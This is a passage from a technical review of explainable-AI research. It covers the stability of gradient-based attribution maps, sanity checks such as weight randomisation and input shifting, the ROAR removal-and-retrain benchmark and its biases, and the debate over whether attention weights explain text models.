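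Suppose there are two features and the contour is a circle of radius 0.01 around the origin. At the point (0.01, 0) the gradient lies entirely along the first feature, and at (0, 0.01) entirely along the second. The two inputs are almost identical and get the same score, but their gradient maps assign all the credit to different features.

Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound. If h is the gradient scaled to length 1, and p and q are two inputs with the same score, then

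‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(p, q)

Here d(p, q) is the shortest distance along the surface, and λ is the largest curvature on the part of the surface near p. In the circle example, λ is 1/0.01 = 100 and the distance along the arc is about 0.0157, so the bound is 1.57, compared with an actual change of 1.41. The theorem requires a smooth network, because a ReLU network has kinks where the curvature is infinite.

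Ghorbani and colleagues explained why attributions for large images are easier to disturb. For a small change δ to the input, the gradient changes by approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the network's second derivatives. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient never changes, but in a nonlinear model tiny changes to many pixels can add up. If a unit has d inputs with equal weights, and the squares of those weights sum to 1, then moving every input by ε in the right direction shifts the unit's weighted sum by ε√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, so the shift is about 388ε. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 inputs, so the shift is about 55ε. This fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that attributions for CIFAR-10 images were harder to disturb.

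The account based on curvature also suggests a remedy. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced every ReLU with a rounded version called softplus, but only while computing the explanation:

softplus(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx))

Softplus with a large β has almost the same shape as a ReLU, while a small β rounds off the kink. The maximum curvature in Dombrowski and colleagues' bound is proportional to β, so lowering β limits how far the gradient can turn. Setting β to about 1 brought the maps for the altered images back close to the originals, as did SmoothGrad. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent for a one-layer network if the noise follows a particular bell-shaped distribution, and they observed that the maps look similar for deeper networks. Softplus needs only one pass, while SmoothGrad needs dozens. Someone who knows about the smoothing can still disturb the maps,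 but much less.

Rounding off the ReLU changes the network that the map describes, which sometimes helps. In the saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero. Replacing ReLU with softplus (β = 1) raises it to 0.27, so x gets some credit for the output, although a tiny change in x there would not change the original network's output.

### Training networks to have stable explanations

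Smoothing leaves the network's decisions unchanged. Another option is to train the network so that its explanations are stable from the start. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made gradient maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola designed a network around the goal, which they called a self-explaining neural network. It computes

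f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

Each hᵢ(x) measures how strongly some concept is present, and θᵢ(x) is its coefficient. In the simplest version, the concepts are the input features. The formula looks like a linear model, except that a neural network computes new coefficients for every input. The explanation consists of the concepts and their coefficients, which the network uses to compute its output, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

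This form alone guarantees very little. With one feature and h(x) = x, the coefficient θ(x) = x gives f(x) = x². At x = 3 the explanation shows a coefficient of 3, but raising x slightly raises the output six times as fast as x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ(x)‖

J(x) is the table of slopes of the concepts with respect to the input, so the second term is the gradient that f would have if the coefficients stayed fixed. In the example, this term is 3 and the true slope is 6, so the penalty is 3. To reduce the penalty, training has to make the coefficients change slowly around each input. A parameter λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. If the penalty completely outweighed accuracy, the coefficients would hardly vary and the network would become an ordinary linear model of its concepts.

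The penalty reduced accuracy only slightly on easy tasks. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the network got 99.11% right without the penalty and 98.7% at the strongest setting, or about 130 mistakes in 10,000 instead of 89. On two tabular datasets, covering reoffending and breast cancer, a strong penalty reduced accuracy, but a mild one often raised it slightly, probably because it discouraged overfitting. These results are only weak evidence of how much accuracy would fall on harder problems, such as reading medical scans.

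Self-explaining networks were also much more stable than the post-hoc methods on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's measure. The comparison was fair on the tabular data, where the concepts were the features themselves. When a network learns its own concepts from images, the measure compares the change in the explanation with the change in the concepts instead of the change in the pixels. A tiny change to the image could then alter the concepts and the explanation together, and the explanation would still count as stable. Readers must also work out what each learned concept means from a handful of example images. For example, one concept in the digit network seemed to the researchers to stand for diagonal strokes.

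In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Jiefeng Chen and colleagues (2019) changed how networks are trained but not their architecture. For each training image, they looked for a nearby image and used Integrated Gradients to divide the difference in the network's loss (its training error) among the pixels. They then penalised the sum of the scores' absolute values. Ordinary robust training only limits how far the loss can rise, so it allows changes that cancel out, such as one pixel contributing +3 and another −3. The new penalty discourages such changes because their absolute values add up to 6. The resulting networks had considerably more stable attributions but usually lost some accuracy on unaltered images.

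*A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) lists related approaches, such as keeping the network's weights small or penalising its curvature directly. All of them produce a new network, so a hospital that already uses a model would have to replace it and validate the new one to get stable explanations this way.

### Different explanations from the same method

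An attribution can also change when the input does not. LIME draws new random variants of the input each time it runs, so two runs on the same patient fit two different linear models. Vascotto and colleagues point out that the coefficients can differ in sign as well as size. Kernel SHAP has a similar problem when it samples combinations of features. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable but only hides the variation, since another seed would have given a different answer. Mishra and colleagues cite Naman Bansal and colleagues, who found that several gradient-based methods for images are also sensitive to settings such as the seed.

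Averaging more samples is the obvious remedy, and the remaining question is how many are enough. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, answered it with a statistical test of whether the feature in first place really belongs there. Suppose two features have estimated scores of 0.30 and 0.25, and the individual samples for each have a standard deviation of 0.2. To separate them at the 5% level, their formula requires about

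(1.96 / 0.05)² × (0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 123 samples per feature

Separating scores of 0.30 and 0.29 would require about 3,070 samples. The algorithm therefore concentrates its sampling on features near the top of the ranking whose scores are close. For one person in a census dataset, marital status led by such a wide margin that the first 100 samples settled its rank. Sampling until a result looks significant would produce too many false claims, so after a failed test the algorithm discards the old samples for that pair of features and draws new ones.

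Goldwasser and Hooker also checked rankings that users had already computed. They trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, explained 30 inputs from each, and repeated every explanation 50 times. The rate of false claims stayed within the chosen limit in every setting. On the German Credit data, which have 20 features, there were more than a quarter of the inputs for which the test could not confirm the top feature at the 5% level. If a bank ran the software again, an applicant who was refused a loan might well be given a different main reason.

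The guarantee covers only sampling error. It means the ranking matches the one the method would give with unlimited samples and the same baseline or replacement data. More samples make the estimate more precise but don't correct errors caused by a poor choice of baseline or replacement data.

### When the network is retrained

Training starts from random weights, so repeating it on the same data gives a different network. Suppose a patient's record contains body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. One network may rely on the first and another on the second, yet both may make the same prediction for every real patient. Their attributions will differ, and both can be right. Averaging attributions over many retrained networks would make them more stable and split the credit between the two measurements, but the average would describe the data and the training procedure more than the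 particular network a hospital uses.

Recent work on tabular data shows that importance rankings can be very stable across retraining. In *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026) used 13 features, such as past accuracy and time since last practice, to predict whether students would answer their next exercise correctly. When they varied the random seed, the split of the data and the version of SHAP, the rank correlations between the resulting feature rankings ranged from 0.989 to 1.000. The conditions were favourable because the larger of the two datasets had about 2.6 million recorded answers and the model was made of decision trees. The rankings were also based on averages over many predictions, which are much steadier than the attribution for one student.

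The same study shows why a stable ranking is not enough. An early version of the data processing leaked the correct answers into one of the features, which inflated that feature's share of the total SHAP importance to 36%. Padi and colleagues found the leak in a separate test, when they removed the top features and retrained the model. The leak would have been present with every random seed and data split, so agreement across them could not have revealed it.

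Stability is harder to achieve with small and incomplete datasets, which are common in medicine. Andrys-Ölek, Tworek and colleagues (2026), in *A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making*, studied 568 patients examined for bladder cancer and deleted up to 30% of the measurements at random. After the largest deletion, six of the ten most important features were still in the top ten with a standard boosted-tree model, compared with nine with the researchers' own tool, CACTUS. However, a random forest did better than CACTUS on the average change in a feature's importance for the full group of patients, so the advantage depends on the measure of stability.

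Modelling choices that hardly affect accuracy can also affect a model's explanations. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation (2026)* compared classifiers that measure the distance between data points differently, and cautioned that their explanations may not be interchangeable even when they perform similarly.

### Stable and wrong, unstable and right

A method that highlights the centre of every image, whatever the network, is perfectly stable but useless. Heavy smoothing brings a method closer to this. If the noise in SmoothGrad is strong enough, the noisy copies retain almost nothing of the original photograph, and the maps for a cat and a fireboat become nearly the same.

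In discussing their own results, Ghorbani and colleagues raised the opposite possibility, that the fault lies with the network. A gradient map is supposed to show how the score responds to tiny changes at one particular input. The maps before and after the input moves can therefore differ and both be correct, if the network's slopes change that fast. On this view, a method that gave similar maps for both inputs would hide how fast the slopes change.

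This reply is correct about what gradients measure, but that does not make them good explanations for a doctor or a loan applicant. Hardly anyone wants to know the effect of changing a pixel by an invisible amount. In the ripple example, the gradients of 2 and 0 are both exact, but the smoothed value of 1 better describes how the score depends on x. For such readers, some smoothing makes an explanation answer their question better. The reply is more persuasive for engineers, who might find an unstable map a useful warning that the network is so jumpy.

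Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measured both properties together. Their sensitivity is the largest change in the scores within a distance r of the input:

SENS = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Their infidelity is the average squared error when someone uses the scores to predict how far the output falls after a change I to the input:

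INFD = E[ ( Iᵀφ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

The average covers whatever changes the researcher chooses, such as adding random noise or blacking out a patch. Yeh and colleagues acknowledged that a constant explanation has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score. Measuring infidelity reveals that such an explanation is poor. The table compares three explanations of the rippled function at x = 0, for a change of 0.1 and a radius r of 0.01.

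| Score given to x | Infidelity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient: 2 | 0.0101 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad average: 1 | 0.0000003 | about 0 |
| Always 0 | 0.0099 | 0 |

The raw gradient predicts a fall of 0.2, twice the real one, so it is no more faithful here than a score of zero. SmoothGrad does well on both infidelity and sensitivity. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that, under certain conditions, a suitable amount of smoothing lowers both.

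The result depends on the size of the change. If x falls by only 0.0001, the output falls by almost exactly 0.0002, as the raw gradient predicts, and SmoothGrad's estimate is half the true value. Researchers therefore have to decide which changes matter before calling one explanation more faithful than another. Most readers care more about larger changes, but these also produce the unnatural inputs that make LIME and SHAP hard to interpret.

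## Testing whether an attribution reflects the network

An attribution can be stable and still have little to do with the network it is supposed to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues could check LIME against small models whose workings they could read, but nobody has a list of the pixels that a deep network used. From 2017, researchers therefore tested attributions indirectly, by changing the network or its data in ways whose effects they understood and checking whether the attributions changed accordingly.

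### Shifting the input

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) begins by adding a constant to every input and correcting the model to match, which should make no difference, since it is like storing the data on a different scale. For example, if the model is f(x) = 2x and the input is x = 1, the prediction, the gradient and gradient × input are all 2. Adding 1 to every input in the dataset makes this input 2, and the corrected model is 2x − 2. The prediction and the gradient are still 2, but gradient × input rises to 4.

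The same correction works for a neural network. If a unit in the first layer computes wᵀx + b and every input shifts by m, changing the bias to b − wᵀm keeps the unit's output the same, so every later layer receives the same values. Kindermans and colleagues argued that a reliable method should give the same attribution for the original and corrected networks, a requirement they called input invariance.

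"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" tests whether attributions stay the same when the input is shifted by a constant and the network is adjusted so that its output doesn't change. It compares two versions of a network for the MNIST digits, one using pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0.

| Method | Same map after the shift? |
|---|---|
| Gradients | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes |
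| Gradient × input | No |
| LRP | No |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | No |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of the darkest value in the data | Yes |

SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method whose maps it averaged.

Most of these failures result from the choice of baseline. Zero means black on the first scale and white on the second, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline compares the digit with a black image in one case and a white image in the other. Both maps can be correct because they describe different comparisons. In the one-feature example, moving the baseline from 0 to 1 along with the data brings the score back to 2. Gradient × input and LRP have a bigger problem because the user cannot change their built-in baseline of zero.

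Kindermans and colleagues also showed how someone could exploit this. They drew a cat and calculated how much to shift each pixel so that the gradient × input map for a digit would resemble the drawing. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the maps from gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients. It appeared in the Integrated Gradients map even with the darkest-value baseline, because a baseline with the same value for every pixel could not cancel a shift that varied between pixels. A baseline shifted by the same amounts would have removed the cat from that map. Anyone would notice a cat in the explanation of a handwritten digit, but Kindermans and colleagues doubted that people would notice a similar manipulation in text or audio.

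This is good evidence that leaving the baseline at its default value can produce misleading maps, but weak evidence that Integrated Gradients misrepresents the network. Passing the test doesn't prove much either. Guided Backpropagation passed because a shift changes neither the weights nor which units are active, but it then failed a more basic test.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

If an attribution map looks the same for a trained network as for one with random weights, it cannot show what the trained network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea.

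In its first test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of a trained network's output layer with random numbers, then those of the layer below, and so on until no learned weights remained. After each step, it recomputed the attribution map and compared it with the original. It also randomised single layers while keeping the rest intact. The networks were Google's Inception, randomised in 17 steps, and smaller ones for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

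For the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a 7 might be labelled 3, and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The labels no longer followed a pattern, so the network had to memorise them, and it did no better than guessing on the test images. They compared its maps with those of a network of the same design trained on the true labels. They argued that if randomly reassigning the diagnoses of CT scans did not change an explanation, it could not have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

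They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways:

- The rank correlation of the scores, which compares the order of the pixels from highest to lowest.
- The rank correlation of the absolute values, which ignores whether a score is positive or negative.
- SSIM (structural similarity index), which compares the maps patch by patch.
- The correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the directions of the edges in each map.

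The correlation between two sets of attribution scores can differ greatly depending on whether the scores' signs are included. If every score keeps its size but changes its sign, the correlation is 1 without the signs and −1 with them.

Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, because their maps changed considerably. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues used a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The Guided Backpropagation map from the trained network was practically indistinguishable from the map they got after randomising all its weights.

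Grad-CAM's pass is not clear-cut. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception stayed about as similar to their originals as Guided Backpropagation's maps did to theirs. Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, which may keep SSIM high, but the result shows that whether a method passes can depend on the similarity measure.

Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized if the attributions kept their signs, but stayed fairly high if the signs were dropped, and people could still make out the bird after several steps. This happens because both methods multiply a gradient term by the input. Suppose five pixels have the values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0.8, and a random network gives them gradients of 0.3, −2, 1, −1 and 2. The products are 0, 0, 0, −1 and 1.6, so the black background stays blank and the digit stands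 out whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, even when the network was trained on random labels.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied that the signs of the scores carry meaning and that their method passes if the comparison keeps them (their reply is reported in Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*). They are right about the method, but the warning still applies to the many people who see heatmaps that show only the size of each score.

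### Why the maps look like the picture

Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses neither a network nor training data, yet its output looked very similar to some of the maps, especially those from Guided Backpropagation. An edge detector may also highlight the outline of the bird in a picture that the network has labelled "bird", and people can mistake that outline for an explanation of the label.

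They showed how edges can get into a map with a very small network, which slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is

∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σ aₖ wₖ, over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel

Here wₖ is the filter weight that falls on the pixel at position k, and aₖ is 1 if the ReLU there is on and 0 if it is off. In an evenly coloured area, all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. At an edge, some are on and some are off, so the gradient differs from that of the surrounding pixels and the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

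Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explained why Guided Backpropagation reconstructs the input image. They proved that in a simple convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, its map is approximately the input image, regardless of the class being explained.

Suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0) and there are four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond positively to the patch, so only they are active, and their average is (1, 0), the same as the patch. The ordinary gradient does not give this average, because it multiplies each active filter by a weight from the next layer. If these weights are 1 and −1, the result is (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops every filter with a negative weight. In a network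 with hundreds of random filters, those it keeps are a random selection of the active ones, so their average still points in the direction of the patch. Combining the results for all the patches therefore reconstructs the image.

This works with a realistic number of filters only if the filters are small. Nie and colleagues got a recognisable image of a cat from a random convolutional network with 256 filters, but only noise from a random network in which each of 4,096 hidden units was connected to the whole image.

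Nie and colleagues' theorem is about random networks. For trained networks, they relied on an approximation and on experiments with VGG-16. The trained filters remove some patches, such as those without edges, so the Guided Backpropagation map shows part of the picture, but what remains hardly depends on the class. When Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed a great deal but the Guided Backpropagation map barely changed.

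These results cast doubt on the early evidence about trust. In 2016, maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM led crowd workers to rate VGG-16 as more reliable than AlexNet. The workers would probably have seen much the same detail in maps from untrained networks, so the 2016 experiment gives little reason to think that people could use these maps to recognise a badly trained network.

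### Does the result depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that a map can stay the same when a network's weights are randomized even if the attribution method works. An MNIST image contains only a digit. If a random network responds to the digit, a map that highlights the digit is correct for both the random network and the trained one, so the method can't be judged by the similarity of the maps. They thought ImageNet photographs, which typically show one centred object, might cause the same problem.

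Researchers designed tasks where a trained network should rely on different parts of the image. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which images were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to name the digit and a second to name the added shape. They also put two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group of classes and ignore the other, which it did with about 77% accuracy.

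Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on these tasks. For the pair of pictures, the Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso after training, whereas the maps from the random network highlighted both. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the randomisation test gives no reason to prefer gradients to Guided Backpropagation and may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

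The evidence is example maps judged by eye, but the designed tasks have known right answers. The result also refutes the strong claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the network. It is compatible with most of what Nie and colleagues found, because in their account the trained filters determine which parts of the picture survive. A network trained to ignore baboons might well filter them out. Guided Backpropagation still seems unable to distinguish between classes within one network, as with the cat and the dog in the Grad-CAM paper. Someone might therefore use it to see which patterns a network picks up, but not why the network assigned one label rather than another.

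### Noise passes the test

Binder and colleagues accepted that an attribution should change when the network does, but objected to ranking methods by how much their attributions change. Several of them had helped invent LRP, which scores poorly on the randomisation test, so they had a stake in the question, though their arguments can be checked independently of that.

Their first objection concerns the measure. SSIM multiplies a comparison of the average values in two patches by

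(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances within the patches, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are pure noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the score, which the test counts as the best possible result. A method that returned random numbers and ignored the network would pass easily. Gradients are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

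The second objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it can't affect the layers above them, so a faithful method must give it a score of zero both before and after randomisation. In VGG-16, evenly coloured areas such as a lake or grass were irrelevant both times. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, which copy signals past a layer, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

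Strong signals also tend to remain influential under random weights. Binder and colleagues proved that when a single unit with random weights receives equal numbers of large and small signals, and the large ones are ten times as strong, the small ones will outweigh a positive total from the large ones only about 3% of the time. Bright regions in the last layer that was not randomized therefore usually dominate the explanation, regardless of the layers above.

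They also found a conflict between tests. They replaced the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs with blurred versions and measured how far the network's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better on this test than gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomisation test.

Binder and colleagues recommended using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check. That seems right, and a fail is more informative than a pass. Their second objection explains why maps might change little while the lower layers are intact, but not why the map in the X-ray example still looked the same when every layer was random.

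### Removing the important pixels

Blurring the patches is a removal test, which checks an attribution more directly. If the scores are right, removing the pixels with the highest scores should harm the prediction more than removing others. Sundararajan and colleagues had rejected such tests because the damaged photographs are unlike the training data.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how serious this problem is. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of the network ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained the same design from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way, and its accuracy was 63.53%, so the remaining tenth of the pixels evidently contained most of the information. Only about 13 of the 76 points the original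 network lost were due to missing information, and the rest were due to the unfamiliar look of the images.

Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), avoids this by training a new network every time:

1. Compute the attribution for every training and test image with the original network.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour. The share removed ranges from 10% to 90%.
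3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution found the informative pixels.

For comparison, they included a random ranking of the pixels and one from an edge detector. The table gives the accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels from the images in two of their three datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes).

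| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| No pixels removed | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Edge detector | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradients | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad of gradients | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad of gradients | 9.23% | 15.69% |

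Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than a random ranking here. SmoothGrad did even worse, and removing the 90% of pixels it ranked highest lowered the retrained network's accuracy by less than two points. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared clearly beat the random ranking, both by a wide margin. SmoothGrad-Squared is a variant of SmoothGrad that squares the scores in each noisy map before averaging them.

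The poor results are partly due to the signs of the scores. The ranking put large negative scores at the bottom, which treated evidence against a class as unimportant. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods before ranking the inputs, all three did slightly better than the random ranking. This makes the original result look less damning, but slightly better than random is still poor for methods that people use to explain decisions.

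VarGrad came close to the top of a test of accuracy, which is puzzling because it gives every feature of a linear model a score of zero.

### What retraining can hide

ROAR tests a new network rather than the one the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

A result where accuracy does not drop is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a patient record gives body temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the network uses only Celsius, a faithful attribution ranks Celsius first and Fahrenheit last. But when the researchers remove Celsius and retrain, the new network learns to use Fahrenheit and does just as well, so the faithful attribution gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues suggested measuring accuracy at several levels of removal, because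 it should fall sharply once the last copy of the information is gone. This helps if an attribution ranks both copies highly, but a faithful attribution for this network ranks Fahrenheit last.

They also noted that when a model does not use some of its inputs, a random ranking can appear better than the correct one. They believed deep networks avoid this problem because every input can contribute to the prediction. That is true in principle, but a network may still give almost no weight to one of two redundant features.

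*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a method removed exactly the pixels that make up a bird, it would leave a bird-shaped hole. The retrained network might recognise the hole, and the method would again score worse than it deserved.

### Smooth maps score better

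Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that probably explains some of VarGrad's success. They compared two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds, neither of which involved an attribution. Removing half the pixels one by one left a retrained network with 71% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so scattered gaps remove much less information than one large hole. Methods that highlight connected regions therefore have an advantage over methods that highlight scattered dots.

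They then blurred the maps from several attribution methods before running ROAR. Blurring needs no access to the network, so it cannot add information about it. In the notation of information theory,

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where A is the original map, Ã is the blurred one, X is the image and Z stands for the network and the method. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. ROAD, a variant that other researchers had designed to reduce the clues in the shape of the gaps, had the same problem, with improvements in 78 of 81. Before any blurring, the smoothness of a method's maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in the ROAR results, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

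Song and colleagues also gave a simple example in which an unfaithful attribution scores better than a faithful one. Suppose there are two unrelated features, and the label always equals the first. If a network relies on the second feature, a faithful attribution ranks that feature as the most important. Removing it leaves the label easy to predict from the first feature, so the attribution scores badly. A map that always ranks the first feature highest gets the best possible score, even though it is produced without using the network.

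*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported a similar pattern. In its ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, accuracy did not drop for Deep SHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM did much better than these three, and slightly better than the paper's own method. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM's smoothness was the reason, and when they smoothed their own maps, the difference disappeared.

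Smooth maps could still be more faithful in some cases, since networks do recognise connected objects. But ROAR cannot establish this, because smooth maps would score higher either way. Gradients and Integrated Gradients may likewise score low because their maps consist largely of scattered dots, rather than because they are less faithful.

### Attention as an explanation of text

Researchers who worked on language had a similar dispute about attention, a component of many text networks. For each word i, the network computes a vector hᵢ that represents the word in its context and a weight αᵢ that is never negative. The weights add up to 1, and the network bases its prediction on the weighted sum

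c = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₙhₙ

Attention weights look like an attribution, with the largest weight on the most important word. They also seem to have an advantage over LIME or gradients, because the network uses them to compute its output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights reflect how recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, reach their predictions in tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. They found that the weights often correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. They then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the trained network fixed. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction, and for many texts they also found a very different set of weights that gave almost the same output.

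Different attention weights can produce the same output. For example, if three words are represented by the numbers 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.9 whether all the attention is on the first word or the second. Similar values are quite likely in a recurrent network, because each word's vector also contains information about the words around it. For the same reason, a high weight on a word does not necessarily mean that the word itself was important.

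Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the alternative weights did not come from any network. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, whereas a network computes its attention with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete new networks to match the original's predictions while making their attention as different as possible. These networks could match the predictions with somewhat different attention, but the difference was generally smaller than in the text-by-text search and varied between datasets.

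They also ran two simpler checks. The first forced the network to give every word the same weight. On some datasets this hardly reduced performance, so attention contributed little to the predictions there and could not explain much about them. The second used the attention weights from a trained network in a simpler model that processes each word without its context. These weights helped the simpler model more than equal weights or the deliberately altered ones did, which suggests that they contain information about which words matter.

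The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that the prediction often does not depend on the exact weights, which is a good reason not to read a single attention map as the explanation. The weak correlation with gradients is less persuasive, since nobody has established that gradients are correct. Finding a second network with different attention would not show that the first network's attention is unfaithful, because two networks can reach the same answers in different ways, and each set of weights could describe its own network accurately. Padi and colleagues still described the question as debated in 2026.

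### Tests in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have not agreed on a single test. ROAR remains common despite its biases. In a 2026 workshop paper, Song and colleagues cite its use in a 2025 paper on attributions for image networks. They recommend keeping ROAR but reporting the smoothness of the maps next to the scores. They also cite 2025 work that estimates how inconsistent the tests are. For text, the ERASER benchmark introduced two measures that remove words without retraining the network. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability after deleting the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words. Either fall can reflect unfamiliar input rather than the importance of the deleted words, because a few isolated words rarely resemble normal text.

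Retraining takes less computation for tabular data, and the problems with pixels do not arise. Padi and colleagues used it to check SHAP on their models of students' answers. Removing the features that SHAP ranked highest reduced performance more than removing the same number at random. However, two simpler rankings did about as well. One adds up how much each feature improves the decision trees when they split on it, and the other shuffles a feature's values and measures how much performance drops. The test therefore supports SHAP's ranking but gives no reason to prefer it to the simpler ones.

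Redundancy is still a concern because a student's position in the exercise sequence and the session number had a correlation of 0.92 in the larger dataset. A retrained model could largely replace one with the other. The ranking is also an average, so the test cannot establish whether SHAP gave the right reasons for the prediction about any one student.

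## How explanations change the trust people report

Testing whether explanations make people trust a model requires users, unlike testing faithfulness, which compares an attribution with a network. Researchers usually ask users directly, through a questionnaire or a question such as "Would you deploy this?", but some instead observe whether users follow the model's advice. The two approaches can give different results, even within a single experiment.

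### Trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour

Lee and See defined trust in automation as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals in an uncertain situation where they are vulnerable. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, argued that researchers should therefore measure trust with questionnaires, as they do for other attitudes. Reliance is following a system's advice, a behaviour that researchers can observe directly. One measure of reliance, weight of advice, is how far people move from their own estimate towards the system's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. If someone values a flat at 200,000 euros, sees a model's estimate of 300,000 and settles on 250,000, the weight is 0.5.

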